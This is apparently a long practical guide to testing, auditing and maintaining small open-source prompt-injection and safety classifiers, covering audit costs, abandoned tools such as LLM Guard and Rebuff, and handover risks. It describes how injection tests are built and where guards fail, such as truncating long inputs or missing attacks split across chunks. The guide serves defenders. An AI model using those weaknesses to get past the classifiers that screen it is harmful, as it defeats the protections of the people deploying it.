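The easiest test uses the adopter's own harmless inputs. Nearly all past traffic is harmless, so the adopter can run the classifier on about 1,000 old inputs and read only the ones it flags. Faulkner and colleagues note that privacy rules often forbid this in large services. In that case, staff can create realistic inputs or volunteer their own. The adopter should run the test on its own machine so that private mail isn't sent to a stranger.

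The test inputs must have the exact form the guard will receive. In Liu's tests, the second version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool results from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard also flagged harmless tool results, including a message confirming a password change, which it scored 1.00. An adopter who tested either classifier only on ordinary prose would not have expected these false alarms. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one of Liu's environments usually did so in the other, so this easy test is a good way to rule out bad candidates early.

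Next the adopter needs harmful examples that nobody has published. Someone who knows the agent can list what an attacker would want from it, such as forwarding invoices or changing a bank account number, and write instructions for each in different styles. The adopter should then insert each instruction into a copy of a harmless input and score both versions. The study of contracts found that a document's score before an injection largely predicted its score afterwards. If a clean contract scores 0.95 and the injected copy scores 0.96, the guard has flagged the contract rather than the attack. Some instructions should go near the end of long documents to test whether the guard cuts off the text before reaching them.

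These examples should go only to the classifier, or to an agent with no access to real accounts. Adopters of image safeguards must not collect or create illegal images for testing. They should ask the releaser which qualified organisation tested the safeguard on such images.

The adopter should then repeat the test for each language and type of input that the agent handles, and keep the results separate. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers caught nearly every attack in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% of those in code. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal passages. Catching all 60 attacks in a group of that size would show a miss rate of less than 5%. A small adopter who can't write 60 attacks for every language can test the two or three most common languages and block or manually review input in the rest.

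All of these tests should use the settings the guard will have in operation. Liu found that labelling a text as a tool result instead of "other" reduced the Sheltron detector's false positives on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. For safeguards that work from written rules, the adopter should also test the exact wording, because Weng and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing the task often changed the score for the same input considerably.

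The adopter should choose the threshold on half of the examples and measure the final results on the other half. Otherwise the threshold will suit the examples used to test it, and the results will look too good. Checking the same texts against a simple list of suspicious phrases also helps, because a classifier that does no better than the list isn't worth installing. An attacker who studies the classifier and keeps adjusting the attack will probably succeed more often than any test on fixed examples suggests.

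The whole plan might take a couple of days for one agent and one language. Adopters with more at stake can also ask independent testers to run it. All adopters will need to repeat at least part of it when the classifier or its inputs change.

### What the releaser should report

The raw counts for each test are the most useful thing a releaser can publish. These are the numbers of attacks, missed attacks, harmless texts and flagged harmless texts. Anyone can use them to calculate recall, precision at their own base rate and the margin of error. For astoreyai's classifier, the entry would be "60 attacks, 11 missed; 56 harmless texts, 1 flagged; same source as the training data".

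The last part of that entry matters as much as the counts. For each test set, the releaser should state whether the classifier or any of its parents trained on texts from the same source. A classifier trained on several datasets should have its leave-one-dataset-out results next to the ordinary score, with the result for each dataset and not only the average. The releaser should also report:

- recall at a false positive rate of 1%, and at 0.1% if there are enough harmless examples to measure it
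- false alarms on ordinary traffic, and separately on harmless text that resembles attacks
- results for each language and type of input, with "not tested" where that is the case
- the threshold, the maximum input length and any other settings used in the tests
- the test script, and the test texts where publishing them is safe and legal

It's worth keeping a few test examples private, since future developers may train on anything published.

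*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a compact safeguard by its developers, sets a good example by disclosing poor results while competitors advertise 99.99%. It states that the safeguard wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless inputs across the tests, and that 25 of the 35 guards in the comparison did better on this measure. It also notes that one of its false positive rates is based on only 26 harmless examples. An adopter can therefore start by testing how often the safeguard flags harmless inputs.

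## Deciding how much outside review is needed and getting it

However much someone tests a safeguard, they only look for problems they have thought of. An outsider may think of others, but outside review takes money or someone's time, and many safeguards need little of it.

How much they need depends on the harm if the safeguard fails silently, how many people have adopted it, whether other protections stand behind it, and how easily adopters could replace it. This rough scale gives up to two points for each:

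| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm from a silent failure** | Annoyance | Lost money or private data | Injury, abuse or ruinous loss |
| **Adopters** | A handful | Hundreds | Many thousands |
| **Other protections** | Would stop most of the harm | Would stop some of it | None, or nobody knows |
| **Replacement** | Takes an afternoon | Takes a few days | Takes weeks, or adopters don't know they have it |

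With 0 to 2 points, the adopter's own checks are enough. With 3 to 5, someone other than the releaser should have read the code and tested the safeguard. With 6 or more, the safeguard needs a paid audit and independent attempts to defeat it. These cut-offs are judgements that nobody has tested. A total can also hide one grave problem among several mild ones, so a safeguard with 2 points for harm and 2 for other protections needs the highest level of review whatever its total.

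### Three cases

**A toxicity filter on a hobby chatbot.** Someone runs a chatbot for 30 friends and wants to block insults. If the filter misses one, a friend reads something rude and the owner deletes it. The filter gets 1 point at most, so an audit would be excessive. The owner should check that the files are genuine, read the model card and try the filter on a few hundred old messages.

A freelancer's email agent can send messages, so an attack that its guard misses could send invoices to a stranger (1 point). If a few hundred people use the guard (1), nothing else checks outgoing mail (2), and testing a replacement would take a couple of days (1), the total is 5 points. The freelancer should want a second person to have read the code that connects the guard to the agent, and an outside tester to have published results from testing the guard on emails and tool outputs. The releaser should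 also offer a private way to report flaws. Requiring the freelancer to approve every outgoing message would lower the total to 3, as long as the freelancer reads the messages, and would probably do more good than any of these reviews.

**A classifier that becomes the default in a popular framework** gets all 8 points. The framework's developers can't know whether an application handles party invitations or medical records, or what other protections it has, and many adopters won't know the classifier is there. Before making it the default, the developers should have a published audit of the exact version, leave-one-dataset-out results, and a report from outsiders who adapted their attacks to the classifier. Before switching to another version, they should ask for new evidence that doesn't come only from the classifier's maker, as LangChain's did.

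### What each kind of review can find

Published prices exist mainly for audits, so the other costs here are estimates.

| Form of review | What it examines | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second reader** | Code, settings and model card | A few hours | Attacks that neither person thought of |
| **Public issue reports** | Whatever users run into | The maintainer's time | Silent failures |
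| **Self-certified badge** | The releaser's account of how the project works | A few hours | Wrong answers, and how well the safeguard detects anything |
| **Automated scorecard** | Repository settings and activity | Minutes | The behaviour of the model |
| **Independent benchmark** | Verdicts on a fixed set of examples | Days of the tester's time | Other kinds of input, and faults in the code |
| **Paid audit with a published report** | Agreed parts of one version | Tens of thousands of dollars | Everything outside the scope, and later versions |
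| **Standing expert panel** | Plans and designs that people bring to it | The experts' time | Whatever the applicant leaves out |

For someone releasing a safeguard alone, a second reader is probably the most useful review for the effort. The reader doesn't need to be an expert in machine learning to ask what happens when an email is too long or the model fails to load. Independent benchmarks are free for the releaser, but few small projects can count on being included. There seems to be no standing panel to review small safeguards, though amateur biologists have had volunteer biosafety panels to consult.

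### What a badge covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives a Best Practices badge to projects that meet its criteria for open-source development. Developers certify their own projects by answering a questionnaire, often with links to evidence. Every entry includes a warning that no set of practices can guarantee that software is free of defects.

OpenSSF's *SafeYolo* entry gives a passing badge to a program that restricts which sites and credentials a coding agent can use. One criterion requires a project to have acknowledged most of its recent bug reports. The developer answered, "No bug reports yet, but I commit to acknowledge bug reports promptly", and the entry counts all eight reporting criteria as met. For security knowledge, the developer cites more than 25 years in the field. That is reassuring if true, but the badge provides no evidence for it beyond the developer's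 word.

A second passing badge belongs to a program that scans AI agents' code for risks. In OpenSSF's *SafeAI*, the answer to a question about cryptographic algorithms describes how users download the program, and the next answer also belongs to a different question. The mix-up is harmless because SafeAI implements no cryptography, but a careful outside reader would probably have caught it.

A developer working alone on a firewall for AI agents has almost finished the badge questionnaire. According to OpenSSF's *aigis*, the project has 1,002 automated tests, and every new detection pattern must come with examples that it should and shouldn't flag. This is good practice, but when the same person writes the patterns and the examples, the tests mostly show that the patterns do what their author intended. The badge criteria don't require recall or a false positive rate on anyone else's attacks.

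The answers are still useful because they are public, so an adopter can follow the links and run the tests. The questionnaire may also prompt a lone developer to set up a private reporting channel. The lack of a badge means very little, since *AgOSS* (2026), a study of farming software and related projects, found badges in only 3 of 66 repositories.

### What a scorecard measures

OpenSSF also offers Scorecard, a program that inspects a project's repository without asking the developer anything. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, describe how it works. Each of 18 checks produces a score s from 0 to 10. Each check also has a weight w, which is 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The total is the weighted average:

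score = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

Scorecard leaves any check that gives no clear result out of the total score. If all 18 checks give a clear result, their weights add up to 105, so adding a file that explains how to report vulnerabilities can raise the total by up to 5 × 10 / 105, or almost half a point. None of the checks runs a classifier on attacks.

Some Scorecard checks also suit small safeguards poorly. The code-review check doesn't apply to a project with one maintainer. To get full marks for maintenance, a project needs at least one change a week over the past 90 days, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). The paper cites a finding that 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0. A finished classifier may not need weekly changes. Scorecard works on GitHub and GitLab repositories, so it can't score a classifier that exists only on Hugging Face.

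Studies disagree about whether projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues found that reported vulnerabilities rose with the score, and that their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. *DCI* (2026) repeats the plausible explanation that projects with good practices tend to be popular, and popular projects get more scrutiny. A safeguard may have no reported vulnerabilities simply because nobody has examined it.

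Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, reached a more favourable result with 146,951 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They counted vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies as well as its own code, and matched packages that scored above the median with similar ones below it. The higher-scoring packages had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, compared with an overall average of 16.4. This result may be partly circular, since one of the 18 checks in the score is for unfixed vulnerabilities.

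In the same matched comparison, higher-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to update dependencies with known vulnerabilities. The delay appeared in smaller and older projects with fewer contributors, while larger and newer ones were faster. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may burden small projects, which is a reason not to demand all 18 from someone releasing a safeguard alone.

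*AgOSS* also points to project size. Its 11 general-purpose projects averaged 983 contributors and had a median score of 5.2, while the 55 made for farming averaged 17 contributors and had a median score of 3.3. But the two groups had similar numbers of vulnerabilities per dependency.

On this evidence, the total score is a poor way to choose between two safeguards, and the individual checks are more helpful. One of them looks for dangerous settings in a project's automated processes, and attackers got into Trivy through a badly configured automated process.

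### Commissioning an audit

An audit is a planned examination by people outside the project, with a stated scope and a report. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source projects, publishes enough about its audits to serve as a guide. Whoever commissions an audit should settle five things before it starts.

**Scope.** An audit can cover much less than its title suggests. OSTIF (2026) lists an audit of curl, a program for transferring data, that covered only the parts that handle HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. An audit of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, covered its automated tests. An audit of an agent guard should cover the plug-in, the code that loads the model, the update process and what happens when the guard fails.

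Least Authority named the exact version of Cryptocat it audited, 2.1.15. A report on a classifier should likewise give the repository's fingerprint, the threshold and the maximum input length, since changing any of them can change the classifier's verdicts.

Auditors miss fewer problems when they have more access. CNCF's *Cortex completes OSTIF security audit* (2026) describes two auditors from the French firm Quarkslab who had the full source code of Cortex, a data-storage project. Before reviewing the code, they got to know the project, studied its threat model (a description of what attackers might want and how they might get it) and consulted the maintainers. Auditors of a classifier also need the weights, details of the training data and permission to run as many inputs as they like.

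The releaser should agree in advance to publish the whole report once fixes are ready, even if it is embarrassing. The report should list what the auditors did not examine. Wilcox-O'Hearn wrote that Least Authority hadn't had time to examine every part of Cryptocat it wanted to. He also linked to a public ticket for each of seven issues so anyone could follow the repairs.

The auditors should retest the fixes, because a first repair can be inadequate. Cryptocat's developers fixed some of the problems and switched off the features that had the rest. Switching off a feature is a good repair for a lone developer who is short of time.

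OSTIF's nine audits for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024 and 2025 cost $642,000, or about $71,000 each. They produced 66 findings, including six of critical or high severity, all of which the projects fixed. That works out to about $9,700 per finding, or $107,000 per critical or high-severity finding. OSTIF (2025) puts the price of finding a vulnerability at "a few thousand dollars", which looks low for these nine audits. But the money also paid for threat models and for fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs and can keep finding faults after the auditors leave.

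Few lone releasers can spend $71,000, OSTIF's average price for an audit. But an audit costs the same however many people benefit, so the share would be $710 each for 100 adopters and 71 cents each for 100,000. That is a good argument for funding audits of widely used safeguards collectively. In March 2026 seven AI and technology organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Even if all of it went on audits at that price, it would pay for only about 175. A small guard has much less code than most of the projects OSTIF audits, so a shorter review might be enough. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists "light-touch security reviews" among its trends for 2026.

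### When the product is a trained model

A code audit of an injection guard could show that it cuts off long emails, or that it lets tool calls through when the model fails to load. Someone also has to attack the classifier and count how many attacks it misses, because the audit would not show that.

Fixing a classifier also takes more retesting than fixing ordinary code. A programmer can fix a missing length check with one line and then test that line, but retraining a classifier to catch one more attack can change how it classifies other texts. The retest therefore has to repeat every test, including the ones the classifier passed the first time.

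The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers much of what a code audit leaves out. The institute wrote it for large developers that want to stop people misusing their models, but its five steps also work for a small guard:

1. **State the requirement.** "Protects against prompt injection" is too vague to test. A better version is "text in an incoming email must not make the agent send files to an address the owner hasn't approved". The requirement should also describe the attacker, such as a stranger who can send many emails but can't see the scores.
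2. **List the safeguards.** The list should cover everything that helps to meet the requirement, including approval of outgoing messages and whatever keeps the protections effective over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include tests on existing datasets, automated attacks and attacks by skilled people. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. **Plan to repeat the assessment.** New attacks can make an old result worthless.
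5. **Decide whether the evidence is enough.** The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirement and gives the argument to outsiders to criticise.

The last step is the biggest difference from an ordinary audit. The freelancer can't tell from a list of fixed bugs whether the guard is good enough for an agent that sends email. A written argument that it is good enough at least gives outsiders something to disagree with. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a full example of such an argument, known as a safety case, though one page would do for a small guard.

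Outsiders should test the whole agent as well as the classifier. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that components that work correctly in isolation can still cause problems. For example, a classifier might handle every short text well but miss an attack because the agent splits long emails into pieces that each look harmless.

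### Review by AI

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws could let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paid for an audit by Calif, a security firm, which used the GPT-5.6 Sol model and discovered the first flaw in August. Google's Wiz team found both flaws independently some weeks later, using models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

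Calif used only generally available models and no special tools. An adopter can review a small guard the same way before installing it and again at each update, since its code is tiny compared with PHP's. Releasers with no colleague to ask can also get a second review this way. But a clean result doesn't prove much. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find "all bugs" with simple prompts. Attackers can use these models too, so adopters can no longer assume that nobody will bother to look for flaws in an obscure guard.

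*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about one of the flaws in PHP since 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. The bugs found in 2024 had seemed impossible to exploit, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Calif's working attack showed that they could be exploited. The foundation called the delay a structural failure and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. The project has one full-time staff member, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

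A lone maintainer could be worse off, because AI has made reports easy to write but not easy to check. OSTIF's list of trends for 2026 also includes "slop reports", a common name for AI-generated reports that nobody checked before sending. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 reports in a month, only two of them real, and needs half an hour to check each one. The maintainer would do 20 hours of unpaid work to find two flaws. Because only 5% of the reports are real, the maintainer has the same problem as an adopter who gets too many false alarms, and may stop reading them.

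Anyone who uses AI to review a safeguard should reproduce the flaw on the latest version before reporting it, and offer a fix if they can. A model can generate thousands of attacks that a classifier misses, and reporting them one at a time would overwhelm the maintainer. It is better to send one report that groups the attacks by type, states how many were tested and how many the classifier missed, and includes a few examples. Maintainers can say in advance that they will close any report without a working example.

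### Reporting flaws privately

Reporting a serious flaw on a public page reveals it to attackers before anyone can fix it. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) recommends a SECURITY.md file that explains how to report flaws privately and lists the versions the project still supports. The file takes a few minutes to write.

For a safeguard, the file should also explain what counts as a flaw. The developer of aigis treats a way around the guard as a vulnerability, promises to acknowledge reports within 72 hours and asks reporters to wait 90 days before publishing. SafeAI's developer treats missed detections as ordinary bugs for the public tracker. Each policy suits some cases. A single missed phrase can be reported publicly, because every classifier misses some attacks and one more miss hardly helps an attacker. A trick that gets almost any attack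 past the guard should stay private until the releaser has a fix or at least a workaround.

A vulnerability is hard to keep secret once several organisations know about it. The security company Chainguard shipped PHP fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive cited reports of attacks as the reason. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up, while *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the official fixes. Whittaker concludes that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacking, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whoever is right, a releaser who receives a serious private report should draft the public warning straight away, in case the news gets out early.

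### Before release or before wide adoption

Reviewing a safeguard before release matters because nobody can fully take it back afterward. People copy it and build on it, and the releaser usually can't warn them. It can also become widely used without notice if a framework makes it the default. Some mistakes, such as publishing a training set that contains abuse images, do harm on the day of release.

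Requiring outside review before release would mostly waste effort, since many models on Hugging Face get hardly any downloads. At $71,000 each, audits would stop nearly all individuals from publishing, leaving large companies as the main source of safeguards. Most small projects also get reviewed only because they are published. Mozilla.ai and Liu could test other people's classifiers because the weights were public, but outsiders couldn't get a copy of Haystack.

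The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Cortex and other open-source projects for running large online services, pays for audits of projects that are already public. CNCF (2024) reports that 13 projects had graduated, the foundation's highest level of maturity, after an audit by OSTIF. By the end of 2025, the programme had found and fixed 131 critical and high-severity issues, according to OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026). These results suggest the audits are effective, but anyone who adopted a project before its audit was exposed to whichever of those issues it already had.

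It makes more sense to do the cheap checks before release and the expensive ones before wide adoption. Before publishing, a releaser can find a second reader, have any sexual images screened, write a SECURITY.md file and put "no outside review yet" at the top of the model card. Whoever is about to multiply the number of users should be responsible for getting an audit. This is usually the maintainers of a framework or a company with a large product, who know when that growth is coming and are more likely to have the money.

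A safeguard for people in serious danger is an exception. If a failure could expose a dissident or a victim of abuse, the review should come before anyone relies on the safeguard, and a small trial with informed volunteers should come before general release. Such a tool gets 2 points for harm even if it has only ten users.

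## Keeping a safeguard working after it is adopted

An audit or test covers one version of a safeguard at one time. A classifier whose weights and settings stay the same will keep giving the same text the same score, but its recall can still fall because the texts it receives change.

### Why an unchanged classifier gets worse

Attackers invent new methods, so a safeguard that isn't updated can miss more attacks over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests collected from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

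The dataset is partly a simulation. The researchers estimated how often each jailbreak should appear on a given day from old copies of a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. They also assumed nobody was trying to evade this particular detector. An attacker who did try would presumably lower its recall faster.

Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new texts removed most of the decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the miss rate fell from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on human labels. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones, and Piet and colleagues expect it to fail against an entirely new technique. An independent developer would also struggle to use this method, because it needs a steady supply of real traffic, which only adopters have.

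Malware detectors decline in a similar way. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on three months of data and then tested on each later month without retraining. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families new to the detector grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of that malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. On a different dataset, another detector's performance hardly changed over four months, so the speed of decline varies a lot.

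The adopter can also cause the decline, for instance by replacing the language model that the safeguard protects. A safeguard that checks a model's answers must then handle the new model's writing style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the answers in a dataset, and the share of harmful answers that safety classifiers missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such classifiers with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several kinds of attack, and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. That result is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automatic classifier had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases.

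Some safeguards take as input not text but embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and an update to the model changes those numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an update by adding random noise to the embeddings while leaving a toxicity classifier unchanged. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An adopter monitoring the confidence scores would have seen little sign of the failure.

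The noise may have been much larger than the turn of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 or 1,024 numbers in an embedding scaled to length 1, which would turn it by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. It is still sensible to retrain this kind of classifier whenever the model changes. Guards that take only text as input, such as Agent Guard and Protect AI's classifier, don't have this problem.

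After a safeguard is adopted, new users may write in languages it handles less well. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a classifier trained on English averaged 64.22 across several languages, while one built on the same model but trained on many languages averaged 81.69. An adopter whose agent starts receiving mail in Swahili may therefore need a different classifier, even if the old one still does well on English mail.

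The adopter's rules change too. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), two classifiers had recall about 12 points lower on a newly added rule than on the rules they had been trained to enforce. Giving the agent new tools can matter even more. In Liu's tests, the second version of Protect AI's classifier raised far more false alarms on tool results than on web pages, so connecting a browsing agent to a calendar or a bank could multiply the classifier's false alarms.

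### LLM Guard and Rebuff

LLM Guard is a free toolkit that screens a language model's inputs and outputs, with 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses. For a while it was a common first choice for people who wanted free protection. Laiyer AI built it, along with the injection classifier that Protect AI now owns. When Protect AI (2024) announced its purchase of Laiyer AI on 31 January 2024, it reported over 2.5 million LLM Guard downloads a month and said it would offer a commercial version.

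Protect AI already had an injection detector called Rebuff. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, dates Rebuff's last release to that same January. The last change to its code came in August 2024, and by May 2025 it had 33 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Protect AI archived it on 16 May 2025, a date given on the page of a rival tool, JailGuard. The company seems to have moved its effort to LLM Guard, which would be an ordinary reason to stop. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey in which developers most often archived projects because of better alternatives or a successor.

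Anyone who moved from Rebuff to LLM Guard at that point was unlucky, because LLM Guard's last release, version 0.3.16, came out the same month, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, development slowed, and the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Ben blames the change of priorities that often follows an acquisition. This is plausible, but Ben's company sells a replacement, and projects also lose their developers without being sold.

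The notice from Protect AI, which Cankurt relays, covers the project's Hugging Face models as well as its code. So LangChain's injection checker, in the version described earlier, uses a classifier by default that nobody maintains. Other people's copies of the classifier may not carry the warning. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is the compressed copy made without retraining, and its date makes the classifier look newer than it is.

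People kept finding LLM Guard after work on it had stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 1,665 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in May 2025. By October 2026 it had about 3,200, so nearly half came after the last release. The package still installs with the usual command. Rebuff's PyPI listing also gives an installation command, and LangChain's documentation still had setup instructions for Rebuff in May 2026, a year after it was archived.

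Anyone who installs Rebuff today also faces a problem with one of its layers, which sends each input to an OpenAI model, by default GPT-3.5 Turbo. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026 and that every request to a retired model fails. With default settings, this layer should have stopped working that day. Whether attacks then got through depended on how each adopter's code handled the error.

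LLM Guard now has a fork with a very similar name, LLM Guard Rails. Its developers promise quick reviews and frequent updates, and they have already updated a component to fix a known vulnerability, CVE-2026-26007. The work is useful and nothing suggests bad intent. But different people control the releases, and an impostor would also choose a similar name, so users shouldn't trust the fork just because they trusted the original. A new user should check the developers' accounts, compare the code with version 0.3.16 and repeat the tests. They should also ask whether the developers have retrained the classifiers, because updating the surrounding code won't help an old classifier recognise new attacks.

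### How often projects stop, and how users react

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues followed 28,100 widely used JavaScript packages from 2015 to 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its developers had said so, or if at least two years of regular work was followed by two years with none. By this strict definition, 4,108 packages, or 15%, were abandoned. Their download and star counts had been similar to those of the packages that survived, so using these counts to choose packages at the start would not have avoided the problem.

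An abandoned project sometimes finds new developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular GitHub projects (16%) lost their core developers, and that newcomers revived 128 of those. Most active maintainers also respond to their users. *What About Our Bug?* found that the typical project among 500 heavily used JavaScript packages responded to 70% of its bug reports. These studies looked at popular software. A classifier that one person published as a side project is probably less likely to be revived or to have its bug reports answered, though nobody seems to have measured this.

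Users are slow to react when a project stops. Miller and colleagues examined 2,288 cases in which a project was still active when a package it used directly was abandoned. The project removed the package in only 419 of these cases (18%), and took 13.5 months on average to do so. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose developers had announced they were stopping as one abandoned without notice. The study can't prove that the notice caused the difference, but it controlled for the projects' age, size and general upkeep, and a notice takes the departing developer a few minutes.

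Adopters of AI models may be even slower to update. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 projects that use downloaded models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. Developers tended to add new models and leave the old ones in place. Some of those old models may be finished and need no changes, but for a safety classifier, somebody has to keep checking that this is still true.

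### What the releaser should promise

A releaser should state how long support will last and what it includes. The statement can be short:

> Version 1.2 was released on 1 December 2026. I will fix security faults until 30 June 2027 and will decide by 31 March whether to continue. I don't plan to retrain the classifier. I take private reports of faults at the address in SECURITY.md.

It is better to promise six months of support and extend it than to promise "ongoing" support, because adopters can see when a promise with an end date has expired. The README for LLM Guard, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, said that its developers were "constantly improving and updating the repository". An adopter couldn't tell from that sentence when it would stop being true.

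Any change to the weights, threshold or maximum input length can change the verdicts, so each change needs a new version number. Before publishing, the releaser should run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of examples and report the raw counts for both. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a single snapshot of data cannot reveal drift, however the tester divides it, so testing also needs fresh examples.

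The developers of prompt-shield, an open-source injection detector, have kept adding new tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the third revision added three outside benchmarks, with 200, 5,968 and 2,108 attacks, none of which the developers had used to design the detector. In these tests, matching known patterns caught at most 35% to 45% of the subtler injections. Publishing these results gave adopters a reason to look for a second protection.

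The security contact has to work throughout the support period. Someone who releases a safeguard alone can name a second person to read reports during an illness or long holiday, even if that person can only post a warning.

A releaser who plans to stop maintaining a classifier should announce it in advance. Commercial providers are a rough comparison. *When the Model Retires* reports that Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its Claude 3 models, and that OpenAI gave a year before closing its Assistants API. A downloaded classifier keeps running after its releaser leaves, so adopters have a less strict deadline for replacing it. But adopters who removed an abandoned package took over a year on average, which is a good reason to announce the decision as soon as it is made. The releaser can also search public code for the classifier's name and write to the largest projects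 that use it. Miller and colleagues found an average of only 19 active projects directly exposed to each abandoned package, so this may be less work than a download count suggests.

When a safeguard is no longer maintained, the releaser should say so in the first line of the model card, the package page and the code repository, giving the date maintenance ended and the last version. A final release that prints a warning when it starts would reach adopters who update automatically. The releaser should leave the files up so that existing systems don't break and nobody can register the old name.

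### Handing over to someone else

Handing a project to a volunteer can keep it maintained or give an attacker control of it. An attacker gained control of xz Utils this way, after strangers had pressed its exhausted maintainer to accept help.

The safest rule is never to hand over a project's name. The releaser archives the project, and anyone who wants to continue it publishes a fork under another name. Adopters then have to choose to switch to the fork, whereas a new owner of the old account can send code to everyone who updates automatically. But a fork starts with no users, and the rule might have prevented some of the revivals that Avelino and colleagues counted.

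A releaser who wants a successor can make the handover slow and public. The successor should have a long record under one identity. The releaser should announce the change, wait 60 days before giving the successor the right to publish, and replace all old passwords and keys. For the first year, a second person should compare each release with the public code before it goes out. These steps might not stop someone as patient as Jia Tan, though the comparison might have exposed the xz backdoor.

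Writing the rule down before anyone asks for control lets a tired maintainer answer pressure from strangers by pointing to it.

### Does a volunteer owe anyone upkeep?

Many developers would object to this list. They gave their software away under "as is" terms, like those in the LLM Guard licence text on DepScope. Miller and colleagues share some of this concern. They note that most projects that depend on a package never contribute to it, and they question how far volunteers should feel responsible for maintaining it. Pressure for more upkeep can also do harm, as it did with xz.

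Someone who spends a weekend building a classifier isn't obliged to maintain it for years without pay just because a thousand strangers downloaded it, but they should tell users what support to expect. A notice such as "No support: I will not update this or answer reports" takes a minute to write and should be enough. GitHub projects have long used a "no maintenance intended" badge for the same purpose. Adopters can then decide whether to maintain a copy themselves, pay someone to do it or choose another safeguard.

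It is fair to expect more from a releaser who invites people to rely on the safeguard. A company that advertises its free toolkit as ready for production and uses it to attract customers benefits from their trust, so it should give a date and keep to it. Whether the law requires any of this is a separate question.

### Installing a safeguard so that it can fail safely

The adopter should first pin the exact version. On Hugging Face, a program that loads a model by name normally gets whatever is currently on the model's "main" branch. The page for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* shows a commit, a fixed snapshot of the repository, whose identifier begins with e6535ca. A program that requests the full identifier will get those files even if someone later changes "main". The adopter should also keep a private copy, because pinning doesn't help if the repository disappears.

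A pinned package can still download files that aren't pinned. JailGuard, for instance, downloads a 90-megabyte model file the first time it runs. The adopter should check that the file's version is fixed too, and download it before the system goes live. The adopter can't pin a model this way if it runs on its provider's servers.

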